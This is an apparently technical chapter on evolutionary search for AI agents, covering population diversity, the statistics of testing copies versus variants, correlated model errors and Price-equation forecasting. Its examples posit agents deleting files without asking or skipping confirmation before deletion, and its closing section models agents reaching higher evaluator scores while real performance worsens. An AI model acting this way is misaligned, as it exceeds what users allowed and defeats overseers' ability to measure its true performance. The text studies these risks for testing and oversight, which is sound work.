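Mouret and Clune compared MAP-Elites with three other methods on small neural networks that had to recognise patterns in an eight-pixel image. Over 20 runs per method, MAP-Elites filled the most cells and also found better top networks than a search that selected for performance alone. The ancestors of the four networks they traced had often occupied distant cells, as agent 6's did in the example. Mouret and Clune described the data as preliminary, and the task was already known to be deceptive, which favours methods that preserve diversity.

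### A walking robot with a stored repertoire

In *Robots that can adapt like animals*, Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014) used this kind of grid to prepare a six-legged robot for damage. Each feature was the share of time that one leg spent on the ground. With six legs and five values per leg, the grid had 5⁶ = 15,625 cells. A search tested millions of gaits in simulation and filled about 13,000 cells, each with the fastest gait it found for that cell.

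When the real robot slowed down, it tried a promising gait from the grid and used the result to update its estimates for that gait and similar ones. If a gait that relied on a broken leg did badly, the robot also lowered its estimates for other gaits that used the leg in much the same way. It repeated this until a gait it had tried reached at least 90% of the best speed it still predicted for any other.

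| Condition | Hand-designed gait | Gait after adaptation (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.24 m/s | 0.32 m/s |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 m/s | 0.24 m/s |
| One leg without power | 0.03 m/s | 0.22 m/s |
| One leg missing | 0.04 m/s | 0.21 m/s |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 m/s | 0.17 m/s |

Across the four kinds of damage, the robot took a median of 66 seconds and eight trials to adapt, even though the simulation had used only an intact robot. The hand-designed gait was a weak baseline because it could not adapt at all. The same kind of trial-and-error learning without the grid was a better comparison, and it did not find a working gait. The results also held when Cully and colleagues picked six features at random from a list of 63, so they did not depend on one clever choice of features.

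The robot's repertoire could be so large because testing a gait in simulation takes little computation. Searches for agents built around language models often test fewer than a hundred candidates. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models* (2026) describes a search that evolves what a learning agent observes and how it is rewarded. The search combines a MAP-Elites grid with islands, and the best candidate on each island moves to the next at fixed intervals. With 30 candidates per run, it typically filled 15 to 20 cells, so at least half the candidates must have entered an empty cell, where they faced no competition. A small grid with broad cells would make selection stronger in such a short run.

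The grid can also preserve variety in tasks rather than agents, as in *DéjàQ* (2026), where it holds questions for training a language model.

### Different code and different behaviour

A population can be diverse in genotype, in behaviour or in both. Suppose that four agents differ only in the rule for giving up on a task:

| Rule | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| Stop if failures ≥ 3 | Gives up after three failures |
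| Stop if failures > 2 | Gives up after three failures |
| Stop unless failures < 3 | Gives up after three failures |
| Stop if failures ≤ 3 | Gives up before it starts |

The first three rules are written differently but always have the same effect. The last rule differs from the first by a single symbol but makes the agent useless. Reordering a neural network's hidden units, as described earlier, also changes the genotype without changing the behaviour.

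*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) shows the same difference on a larger scale. It evolves programs that play Core War, a 1984 game in which programs share a computer's memory and try to make each other crash. In each round, a language model rewrites programs, and MAP-Elites keeps the best one for each combination of memory use and number of parallel processes. Each round's winner joins the opponents that the next round's programs have to beat.

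Kumar and colleagues first evolved programs against one human-written opponent at a time. On average, each program beat or tied with only 27.9% of 294 human-written programs, although together they beat or tied with 96.3%. They then ran the full system 96 times from different starting programs, adding each round's winner to the opponents. Over the rounds, the winners beat or tied with more opponents they had never met. Their results against these opponents also became more alike across the 96 runs, but their code did not. Different programs were converging on a similar way of playing, though this effect was weak and showed up only when the researchers combined many runs.

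Replacing the MAP-Elites grid with a single cell made the programs evolved in each round worse, especially in later rounds. Diversity within a round therefore helped the search, even though the winners of separate runs were becoming more alike.

Agents with similar genotypes can also behave very differently. Vassiliades and Mouret (2018) argued in *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation* that the best agents in a grid are likely to have similar genotypes even if their behaviours are widely spread, because good solutions often have much in common. A search could use this similarity by crossing agents from different cells, but in that case a program that deleted agents with similar genotypes would delete useful behaviours.

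Language models can reduce diversity of genotype before selection begins. Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026), in *Mutation Without Variation*, had language models change small programs for an agent in a grid world 300 times in a row, accepting every valid change. In 87% of these chains, over 93% of the changes led back to a program structure that had already appeared. Replacing random parts of the programs did not produce comparable repetition. Directed changes can therefore narrow the range of variants, at least for simple programs, and methods that act only on selection cannot preserve variants that mutation never produces.

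However, the models received only the current program at each step, with no record of the structures they had already used. Gurkan and colleagues also did not measure behaviour. "If there is a wall ahead, turn left, otherwise move forward" and "if there is a hazard ahead, move forward, otherwise turn left" have the same structure in their analysis, but the second sends the agent into the hazard. The loss of behavioural diversity may therefore be smaller than these figures suggest.

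### Measuring diversity

No single number captures both kinds of diversity, and every measure has blind spots:

| Measure | Kind of diversity | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Number of first-generation agents with living descendants | Genotype | How much the descendants have changed |
| Number of edits needed to turn one program into another | Genotype | Whether an edit matters: renaming a variable can count for more than reversing a rule |
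| Distance between text embeddings, the lists of numbers a model uses to represent text | Genotype | Small edits with large effects |
| Number of distinct program structures | Genotype | Changed values and actions within a structure |
| Share of grid cells filled | Behaviour | Features outside the grid, and how good the agents are |
| Share of tasks on which two agents get different results | Behaviour | Tasks outside the test, and different ways of reaching the same result |

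Kumar and colleagues used text embeddings to measure the diversity of code. In a separate test, a simple model used these embeddings to predict what share of human-written opponents a program would beat or tie. It explained about 46% of the variance on programs outside its training data, so the embeddings contain some information about behaviour but cannot replace running the programs.

A grid's features can also describe the genotype, even when the designer wants to preserve different behaviours. The search for learning interfaces used the number of inputs and the size of the reward code as its features. Two reward functions of different sizes can produce the same behaviour, so filling more cells does not guarantee that the trained agents will act differently.

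Mouret and Clune defined coverage as the share of fillable cells that a search filled. If all six cells in the coding example can be filled, its coverage is 4/6, or 67%. Coverage doesn't depend on the agents' scores, so Mouret and Clune also measured reliability, which divides each agent's score by the best known score for its cell, counts an empty cell as zero, and averages the results. If the best known scores for the filled cells were 50, 80, 70 and 40, the reliability would be (50/50 + 60/80 + 70/70 + 20/40 + 0 + 0)/6 = 0.54.

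Comparing results task by task needs no grid, but noise can make agents look more different than they are. Even two exact copies get different results on a task that they solve half the time. To correct for this, a researcher can run each agent twice and subtract the average disagreement between an agent's own two runs from the disagreement between the agents. For a task that the agents solve with probabilities p₁ and p₂, the calculation is

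[p₁(1 − p₂) + p₂(1 − p₁)] − [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] = (p₁ − p₂)².

The expected result for exact copies is zero. If two variants disagree on 20% of tasks and each disagrees with itself on 15%, the remaining 5% means that their success rates on a given task typically differ by √0.05, or about 22 percentage points. With only 50 tasks, that 5% is two or three tasks and could be due to chance, so a reliable estimate needs more tasks or more runs.

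## Testing varied populations and exact copies

A test of some agents is evidence about others only to the extent that they share faults. Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents, and any design it picks has a 1% chance of carrying a certain defect, such as deleting files without asking. If the agents are exact copies, there is a 1% chance that they all have the defect and a 99% chance that none do. If they are variants whose defects arise independently, about ten will have it, and there is a 99.996% chance (1 − 0.99^1000) that at least one will.

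The expected number of defective agents is ten either way, but the spread around it is very different. For n agents, its standard deviation is

√(n·p(1 − p)·(1 + (n − 1)r)),

where p is the chance of the defect and r is the average correlation between two agents' defects. The correlation is 0 if one agent's defect says nothing about another's, and 1 if the agents always share it. Lineages lie in between:

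| 1,000 agents | Expected number defective | Standard deviation | Chance that at least one is defective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copies | 10 | 99 | 1% |
| 20 lineages of 50, whose members share any defect | 10 | 22 | 18% |
| Independent variants | 10 | 3 | 99.996% |

### What a clean test shows

In practice, nobody knows the 1% in advance, so testers have to estimate it. If a share q of independent variants is defective, the chance of finding no defect in n of them is (1 − q)^n. Setting this to 5% gives

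q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

If testers find no defect in 300 variants, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of variants have one. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* traces the rule to a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley and recommends it to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication.

The rule assumes that the test always exposes the defect. If a defective agent misbehaves in only one run out of ten, a single clean run from each of 300 variants gives a limit of about 10%.

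For exact copies, the same calculation applies to runs instead of agents. After 3,000 clean runs, testers can put the failure rate per run below 0.1% for every copy. If they divide the 3,000 runs among 300 variants, each variant gets ten, and ten clean runs only show that it fails less than 26% of the time. Testers still learn something about the population as a whole, but much less about the agent a given customer will use.

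### How common descent shrinks a sample

If testers draw 300 of the 1,000 agents at random and find no defect, few of the other 700 are likely to be defective, however closely the agents are related. But testers may also want to know whether the search that produced these agents will produce sound ones next time, or whether lineages missing from the sample are sound. Testing a sample of close relatives gives much weaker evidence on both questions.

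Suppose the 300 agents come from ten lineages of 30, and members of a lineage always share the defect. The tests then contain only ten independent results, and the upper limit rises from 1% to 26%. More generally, n correlated results are worth

n_eff = n/(1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. This number is the effective sample size. *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives it by comparing variances. Each yes-or-no result has variance p(1 − p), and each pair of results has covariance r·p(1 − p). Adding up the n variances and n(n − 1) covariances and dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

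p(1 − p)·(1 + (n − 1)r)/n.

An average of n_eff independent results has variance p(1 − p)/n_eff, and setting the two equal gives the formula. With r = 0.1, 300 variants count as 300/30.9, or about ten. Testing more relatives barely helps, because the effective size can never exceed 1/r:

| Correlation r | 300 agents count as | 3,000 agents count as | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 75 | 97 | 100 |
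| 0.1 | 9.7 | 10.0 | 10 |
| 0.4 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Testers who want to judge the search should therefore test agents from more lineages before testing more agents from each. If no agent fails, there are no failures to correlate, so testers have to estimate r from other defects or from similar systems.

### Programs that fail on the same inputs

Engineers faced the same question when they began running several versions of a program side by side and taking a majority vote. If three versions each fail independently on one input in 1,000, all three fail together on one in a billion. Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently.

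Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, without discussing the work with each other. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. After passing 200 acceptance tests, all 27 ran on the same million random inputs, and the researchers compared their output with that of a carefully checked reference program. Six never failed, and 23 were correct on more than 99.9% of inputs.

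Yet two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, whereas independent failures at the same rates would have produced about 126 such inputs. Eight programs failed on each of two inputs. About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program. For instance, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when the computer rounds.

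Knight and Leveson suggested that different people make the same mistakes because some parts of a problem are harder than others. They tested one small application and concluded that calculations that assume independent errors overstate the benefit of voting, not that voting is useless. Some proponents of the method criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson published a reply.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), and their results support the original finding. They gave the agents the same specification but varied the scaffold, the model and the programming language. Of 69 programs, 48 passed the acceptance tests. Across a million inputs, two or more of these failed on the same one 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if they failed independently. Most of the faulty programs made the same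 mistake of computing the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle containing them, which can be a different circle.

Voting still helped: the average program failed on 387 inputs, and the average group of three failed on 131. But more than half of the individual failures came from one bad program, which the other two in its group could easily outvote. Voting could not correct a mistake that two programs shared, so groups with two programs from the largest cluster of failures still failed on up to 419 inputs.

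Tests can disprove independence much more easily than establish it. To confirm directly that three programs fail together less than once in a billion inputs, testers would need to run three billion inputs without a joint failure. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the very low failure rates that life-critical software needs.

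### Shared mistakes among language models

Language models from different companies also make many of the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when they came from different companies, so improving models may reduce their mistakes without making the remaining mistakes more independent.

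*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) converted such correlations into effective sample sizes. Nine models from seven families judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether one followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, so the nine models counted as 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent ones. A majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Independent voters with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong in 9% of cases.

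Choosing models from different families hardly helped. The correlation was 0.39 between families and 0.44 within them. Varying the prompts and temperatures also had almost no effect. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46.

The problem extends beyond such judgements. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), three models' errors on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. By the same formula, the three models count as about 1.2 independent ones. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. A vote among 15 models was right only 84.3% of the time, even though at least one model had the correct answer for 98.4% of the questions.

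Repeated runs of one model add even less. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that ten ratings from the same model were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. Rerunning an exact copy can average out its sampling noise, but not a mistake it makes every time.

These studies mostly used questions with fixed answers. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, studied programs, which are closer to what an evolutionary search produces. They collected programs from twelve models for 224 problems, then measured how much of the reliability gain expected from independent failures a vote achieved:

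| Five programs from | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|
| One model | 24% |
| Two or more models | 44% |
| One prompting strategy | 42% |
| Two or more prompting strategies | 44% |

Changing the model made a clear difference, but changing the prompt made almost none. The prompts differed only in general advice, such as to think step by step or to be unconventional, so a search that rewrites prompts in more detail might do better. The programs' failures also coincided more on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum size, so a test with only typical inputs would make the programs look more independent than they are.

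### Agents evolved around one model

Most of the agent searches described earlier evolve scaffolds around a frozen model, so their variants are more closely related than models from different companies. None of the studies above measured r in an evolved population, but some compared agents with the same model and different scaffolds.

*ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) ran 22 combinations of model and scaffold and grouped 1,244 failures by cause. Of the nine pairs of agents it treated as closely related, six had the same model in different scaffolds and three had two versions of a model in the same scaffold. Four of the nine pairs (44%) shared at least one cause of failure, compared with 26 of the other 181 pairs (14%). The difference is in the expected direction, but nine pairs is a small sample, and several of them contain the same agents.

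In *Failure as a Process* (2026), seven models each ran in three coding scaffolds. Changing the scaffold greatly affected how many tasks a model solved, but misuse of information was the most common kind of error in all 21 combinations, causing between 44% and 80% of failures. This category is broad, so two agents could both misuse information and still fail on different tasks. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) found that when agents tried to reproduce scientific results, the same model could solve different tasks in different scaffolds, even when its overall scores were similar.

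The correlation r therefore depends on the defect. It may be close to 1 for gaps in the shared model's knowledge. If a mutation broke one agent's file editor, only that agent and its descendants are likely to have the fault.

Suppose a model has a 1% chance of a defect that no scaffold prevents, and each scaffold has a separate 1% chance of a defect. If 1,000 agents are exact copies, the chance that all are defective is about 2%. If they share the model but have different scaffolds, that chance is 1%, and in the other 99% of cases about ten agents are defective. In this example, varying the scaffolds only halves the risk of total failure and makes it almost certain that some agents are defective.

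### Finding a fault and repairing it

Once a fault has appeared in one exact copy, developers can reproduce it in any other under the same conditions. With variants, they first have to find out which others have it. One failure doesn't show that an agent has a lasting fault, because the task may have been unusual. Huang and colleagues checked this by building new tasks that kept the suspected cause of a failure but changed the setting. Of 119 suspected causes, 48 never reproduced the error in at least three new tasks, while 20 reproduced it in at least two-thirds of them. The results of such tests apply to every exact copy but may not hold for other variants.

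One change and one round of tests are enough to repair every exact copy of an agent. The Darwin Gödel Machine's developers paid roughly $350 to test an agent on 60 tasks. At that price, testing a repair would cost about $350 for a set of exact copies, $7,000 for one agent from each of 20 lineages, and $350,000 for 1,000 variants tested separately.

Testing one agent per lineage is a compromise, because the same fault can behave differently in different programs. Two of Knight and Leveson's programs failed to recognise that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. This fault made one program fail on 231 inputs and the other on only 37, all among the 231. A test that exposed the fault in the first program would therefore usually have missed it in the second. A repair that works in one variant could also fail in another whose code uses the repaired part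 differently.

A change to the scaffold may also fail to fix the model's own faults. In *Three Roles, One Model* (2026), developers put a model in a scaffold that summarised long histories and corrected faulty tool calls. Failures from overlong inputs disappeared, and the share of failures caused by wrongly formatted calls fell from 17.8% to 9.5%. But failed tasks fell only from 163 to 158, because errors in reasoning and planning rose from 26% to 34% of failures. If developers replace the model to fix such errors, they change every variant at once and have to test each lineage again. A fault in a shared model can therefore affect as many agents as a fault in exact copies and take far more work to repair.

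### Recalling agents

If exact copies of an agent have a fault, the company running them has to stop them all and has no unaffected agent to take over the work. With variants, it can keep some running if it knows which ones don't have the fault. A record of every agent's parents helps identify them. If the fault came from a mutation in one agent with 40 descendants still running, the company stops those 40 first. Crossover and merging can carry the fault into other lineages, so the record has to list all parents.

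If a fault arose more than once, tracing ancestry from one occurrence will not find every agent that has it. The four programmers who compared cosines did not copy from each other, and a language model that writes every mutation can easily make the same bad edit in unrelated agents. The company therefore also needs to test how agents outside the suspected lineage behave.

Such a test can be wrong. Suppose it detects the fault in 90% of the affected agents and wrongly flags 2% of the others. If ten of 1,000 variants are affected, the company would stop nine of them along with about 20 sound agents, and leave one faulty agent running. If the agents are exact copies, the company can repeat the test on the single design until it is confident of the answer.

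### When to use copies and when to use variants

If each defective agent does the same amount of damage, exact copies and independent variants have the same expected damage in the 1,000-agent example, so the choice between them depends on how damage grows with the number of defective agents. If one defective agent could do most of the harm, for instance by leaking a database that all the agents can access, copies are safer because the chance of having at least one is 1% with copies and almost 100% with independent variants. If the worst outcome is that all the agents fail at once and a hospital or power grid loses a service it depends on, variants are safer, as long as their failures are not strongly correlated.

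Exact copies suit work in which people must explain and repair failures quickly, because every test and incident adds to what people know about the same design. When agents can check each other's answers, a varied population is a better fit. A fault that appears in a few of the agents can then serve as a warning, though it is of little use if nobody can trace which others have the fault.

A company can also run a few designs with many copies of each. With five designs and 200 copies of each, a budget of 3,000 test runs allows 600 runs per design, compared with three runs per variant if all 1,000 agents were different. If all 600 runs of a design are clean, they are enough to bound its failure rate below 0.5% per run. If each design independently has a 1% chance of being defective, the chance that at least one is defective is 4.9%, but a single defective design affects only a fifth of the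 agents.

More designs would probably add little independence. In Kohli's experiment, groups of five models provided 90% of the effective votes of all nine. Having a few designs that fail on different tasks matters more, and the company can check for this with the noise-corrected comparison of task results from the previous section. Using different underlying models is a sensible start, but the high correlations between models from different companies show that it is not enough by itself.

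## Forecasting how a population changes over generations

Tests measure the agents that exist today, but if the search continues, the next generation will contain them in different proportions. Whoever runs the search may want to predict how common a useful or dangerous trait will soon become. Part of this prediction is a simple calculation, because a trait spreads if the agents that have it leave more offspring than those without it. But the calculation covers only existing traits, and the most important changes in a search often come from new ones.

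### The Price equation

In the early 1970s, the biologist George Price published a formula that splits the change in a population's average trait into a part due to selection and a part due to changes in the trait between parent and offspring. *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* (Frank, 2012) derives the formula in a few steps.

Sort the agents into types. Type i makes up a share q_i of the population, has the trait value z_i and leaves w_i offspring per agent, while w̄ is the average number of offspring over all agents. The share of the next generation that descends from type i is then

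q_i′ = q_i·w_i/w̄.

Let z_i′ be the average trait value of those descendants, which can differ from their parents' value. The population's average changes by

Δz̄ = Σ q_i′·z_i′ − Σ q_i·z_i.

Adding and subtracting Σ q_i′·z_i separates the two parts:

Δz̄ = Σ (q_i′ − q_i)·z_i + Σ q_i′·(z_i′ − z_i).

Putting q_i·w_i/w̄ in place of q_i′ gives the usual form of the Price equation:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w·Δz)/w̄.

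The covariance, Cov(w, z), is the average of w·z minus the product of the two averages. It is positive if agents with more of the trait leave more offspring. In the second term, Δz is the average trait value of an agent's offspring minus the agent's own, and E is an average over all agents. Multiplying by w gives more weight to parents with more offspring and none to agents without offspring.

Suppose that 10% of agents check their own work and leave 1.5 offspring each, while the others leave one. The trait's value is 1 for agents that check their work and 0 for the rest, so its average is the share of agents that have it. The average number of offspring is 0.1 × 1.5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.05, and the covariance between the trait and the number of offspring is 0.15 − 1.05 × 0.1 = 0.045. If every offspring copies its parent perfectly, the second term is zero and the share rises by 0.045/1.05, or 4.3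 points, to 14.3%.

If one in five offspring of the checking agents loses the trait, the second term is 0.1 × 1.5 × (−0.2)/1.05, or −2.9 points, and the share rises only to 11.4%. Repeating the calculation gives:

| Generation | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect copying | 10% | 14.3% | 20% | 27.3% | 36% | 45.8% | 55.9% |
| One in five loses the trait | 10% | 11.4% | 13.0% | 14.6% | 16.3% | 18.1% | 20.0% |

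In the first row, most agents check their work by the sixth generation, although no individual agent has changed its behaviour. In the second, the share levels off at 40%, where the losses cancel the gains. *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection* (2011) describes such a balance as common, because selection often improves a trait while imperfect transmission degrades it.

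These are expected values. In a population of 100 agents, the actual share after one generation could be anywhere from about 7% to 21% by chance, even with perfect copying.

### When the change comes from copying

Transmission can also make a trait more common. If a language model writes the mutations and adds self-checking to one in ten offspring of the agents that lack it, the second term becomes 0.9 × 0.1/1.05, or +8.6 points. Selection adds another 4.3 points, so the share rises to 22.9%, with two-thirds of the gain coming from the model's edits.

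*Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* uses songs to argue that a steady trend in culture need not come from selection. Songs might get simpler with every generation of singers because simple songs have more imitators, or because singers simplify what they learn, since simple songs are easier to remember. Selection is the only plausible source of such steady improvement in genetic evolution, but not in culture or in a search where a language model writes the offspring. If a search records every agent's parents, researchers can calculate how much of the change came from selection and how much from differences between parents and their offspring.

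### What the equation needs to be told

Critics have called the Price equation a tautology. Van Veelen and colleagues compared it to the footballer Johan Cruyff's advice to always score one more goal than the opponent. Frank agrees that the equation is true by definition, but thinks the critics confuse a general theory of selection with a model of a particular case. The critics have a point about forecasting, because the equation gives an exact breakdown of a change only after the offspring exist. A forecaster has to get the numbers of offspring and the copying errors from another source.

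Even with those numbers, the averages of one generation aren't enough to forecast two generations ahead. *A Model for the Generation and Transmission of Variations in Evolution* (2013) notes that this requires the full distribution of the trait. For example, two populations undergo score-proportional selection with perfect copying. In one, half the agents score 40 and half score 60. In the other, 20% score 30 and 80% score 55. Both have an average score of 50 and a variance of 100, and both averages rise to 52 in the next generation. One generation later, the first population averages 53.8 and the second 53.3. Without new variants, they end at 60 and 55.

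### The breeder's equation

Animal and plant breeders use a shortcut that needs only a few averages:

R = h²·S.

The selection differential S is how far the chosen parents' average trait lies above the population's average, counting each parent once per offspring. The response R is how far their offspring's average lies above that same population average. The heritability h² is the slope of the line that best predicts an offspring's trait from its parent's.

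The formula follows from the Price equation, whose selection term, Cov(w, z)/w̄, equals S. If h² is 0.25, a parent 10 points above the average is expected to have offspring only 2.5 points above the average, so 7.5 points are lost in transmission. In general, transmission reduces the gain from selection by (1 − h²)·S, leaving h²·S.

For example, suppose a population averages 50 points, its chosen parents average 58 and their offspring average 52. The selection differential S is then 8, the response R is 2 and the heritability h² is 2/8, or 0.25. If the next parents average 6 points above their own population, their offspring are forecast to average 0.25 × 6, or 1.5, points above it. When agents are copied unchanged, h² equals the reliability of the scores, because a copy inherits its parent's true score but not the luck in its measured score.

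The shortcut assumes that without selection, the offspring would have the same average as the current population. To check this, the search can also copy and mutate a few parents picked at random. If their offspring average 51 instead of 50, mutation alone added one of the two points gained, and selection added the other. Harmful mutations would lower the average.

The estimate of h² also goes out of date. *The inductive theory of natural selection* (2014) rewrites the covariance as a slope multiplied by the trait's variance. The same preference for high scores therefore produces a smaller S once the agents become more alike, and h² also falls if the scores stay as noisy. A forecast that extends the early gains in a straight line will usually be too optimistic.

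### Traits that come along with the score

The Price equation works for any trait, including one that the score doesn't measure. Suppose 50 of 100 agents have a better editing tool, and 40 of those 50 also skip a confirmation step before deleting files. Only 10 of the other 50 agents skip it. Agents with the tool leave two offspring each, and the rest leave one. In the next generation, 90 of 150 agents skip the step, which raises the share from 50% to 60%. The share reaches 68% a generation later and eventually 80%, when every agent has the tool.

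Selecting for one trait can also change a second trait, which breeders call a correlated response. For traits measured on a scale, the forecast replaces h² with the slope that relates the offspring's second trait to the parents' score. If offspring cost 20 cents more per task for each extra point their parent scored, choosing parents 8 points above average raises the offspring's cost by $1.60 per task. The Darwin Gödel Machine's higher-scoring agents generally cost more to run.

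An operator can spot such a shift before copying any agents. In the example, 50% of the agents skip the confirmation step, but the figure is 60% when each agent is weighted by its planned number of offspring. This comparison works only for traits that somebody has thought to measure.

### When fitness depends on the other agents

All these forecasts assume that each type keeps leaving roughly the same number of offspring. This assumption fails if agents compete and their success depends on whom they meet.

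Imagine three types of card-playing agent. Bluffers beat cautious players, who give up too easily. Callers beat bluffers by refusing to give up, and cautious players beat callers by betting only on strong hands. Let each agent leave one offspring, plus the share of the population it beats, minus the share that beats it. With 60% bluffers, 20% callers and 20% cautious players, a caller leaves 1 + 0.6 − 0.2 = 1.4 offspring. The expected shares are:

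| Generation | Bluffers | Callers | Cautious players |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 50% | 41% | 8% |
| 4 | 16% | 74% | 9% |
| 6 | 2% | 72% | 26% |
| 8 | 1% | 32% | 67% |
| 10 | 2% | 1% | 96% |

Callers make up 1% of generation 10, but a forecast that held each type's number of offspring at its first value (1.4 for callers) would have put them at 91%. The average win rate can't reveal this error, because every win is another agent's loss and the average therefore stays at one half throughout.

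A program that knew exactly who beats whom could still calculate the whole table. But in a population of 100, only one caller is left by generation 10, and the long-run outcome depends on whether it happens to leave offspring. If it does, the cycle can continue; otherwise, nothing can stop the bluffers from coming back and taking over for good.

An agent's success can depend on other agents it never meets. Ferguson and Lalejini (2026), in *Identifying potentiating events in evolutionary search using replay experiments*, point out that fitness sharing and lexicase selection both create this dependence. Under lexicase selection, an agent that solves a rare task loses its advantage as soon as others solve it too. In Avida, the system of self-copying programs, such interactions produced cycles and, according to *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability*, also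 drove the evolution of more complex programs.

### How fast learning and search change a population

Selection can only spread traits that some agents already have, but learning can change the agents themselves. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) compares how fast a population adapts without inherited learning, with it, and with a search that the agents direct.

In their model, an agent's behaviour is a single number f, its probability of choosing action a over action b. In each generation, action a succeeds with probability p, and every agent that chose it leaves m offspring while the others leave none. Otherwise only the agents that chose b reproduce. All agents face the same outcome, so a lineage that always chose a would die out the first time b succeeded. A lineage's size grows on average, in logarithms, by

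log m + p·log f + (1 − p)·log(1 − f)

per generation, which is highest when f = p. The growth that a lineage loses by having a different f is its growth regret:

R_p(f) = p·log(p/f) + (1 − p)·log((1 − p)/(1 − f)).

Now the environment changes, and p goes from 0.4 to 0.6. One agent in 10,000 already has f = 0.6, while the rest still have 0.4 and a regret of 0.081, so they grow about 8% less per generation. Lo and Zhao call this initial regret Δ and compare three ways for the population to recover:

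| Mechanism | What happens in each generation | Long-run rate at which regret falls | Generations until 1% of the regret is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection alone (Darwinian) | The adapted lineage outgrows the other | 2Δ = 0.16 | 145 |
| Inherited learning (Lamarckian) | The other lineage also closes a share λ of its gap to 0.6 and passes this on | −2·log(1 − λ) = 0.21 | 22 |
| Agent-directed search | Before learning, it also makes n variants and keeps the best | 0.21 + 2G = 0.82 | 6.2 |

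The figures use λ = 0.1 and one variant per generation, which closes a random share of the gap, up to ρ = 0.5. G is the average amount by which search reduces the logarithm of the gap. The times are averages over 200,000 simulated histories.

Selection alone is slow here mainly because the adapted lineage starts out so rare, whereas learning doesn't depend on a rare lineage growing. Growing from one agent in 10,000 to a substantial share takes roughly log(10,000)/Δ, or 114 generations. If only one agent in a million had the right behaviour, it would take about 57 more, and if none had it, selection alone could never adapt the population.

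Inherited learning has the higher long-run rate only if

λ > 1 − e^(−Δ),

which comes from comparing the rates in the table. In the example, the threshold is 0.078, so λ = 0.1 is only just enough. With λ = 0.01, the population took 223 generations, longer than with selection alone, even though selection was still operating. As the slow learners improve, the adapted lineage loses its advantage over them and stops spreading. Search always adds to the rate of learning, so once λ is above the threshold, agent-directed search is the fastest of the three. For average times, Lo and Zhao prove this ranking only for sufficiently strict targets.

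### What more variants add

The gain from search, G, always grows with the number of variants, but each one adds less than the last. If a single variant can close the whole gap (ρ = 1), G equals 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n, so ten variants give 2.9 times the gain of one. If a variant can close at most half the gap, G cannot exceed log 2, or 0.69, and one variant already gives 0.31. In the simulations, the time to remove 99% of the regret fell from 6.2 generations with one variant to 4.1 with five and about 3.7 with twenty.

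When variants cost money, there is therefore a limit to how many are worth making. Suppose each variant costs a twentieth as much as a generation of learning, and λ = 0.1. The cheapest choice is then nine variants if ρ is 1, five if it is 0.5, three if it is 0.2, and no search at all if it is 0.005. An agent optimizing only for speed would make as many variants as it could run in parallel.

### Faster progress towards a wrong target

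Lo and Zhao then change the evaluator so that both search and learning aim at a wrong value of f. They prove that the agents approach this wrong target exactly as fast as they would the right one, and that they reach it sooner with more variants. The agents' true regret never settles at zero.

If the right value is 0.6 and the evaluator rewards 0.7, agents that start at 0.4 close about nine-tenths of the gap to 0.7 in six generations. They pass 0.6 before then, so their real performance improves at first and then gets worse, while their scores keep rising. An independent check in the early generations would not reveal the problem.

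In the model, the population as a whole eventually recovers, because the small adapted lineage keeps f = 0.6 and reproduction depends on real outcomes, not the evaluator. But the lineage's advantage over agents at 0.7 is only 0.023 per generation, so it takes about 400 generations to grow from one in 10,000 to half the population. The smaller the evaluator's error, the longer this takes.

Most searches for AI agents have no such safeguard, because the score also determines which agents reproduce. If the same flawed evaluator were used for both, selection would also push towards 0.7, and the agents with the right behaviour would disappear.

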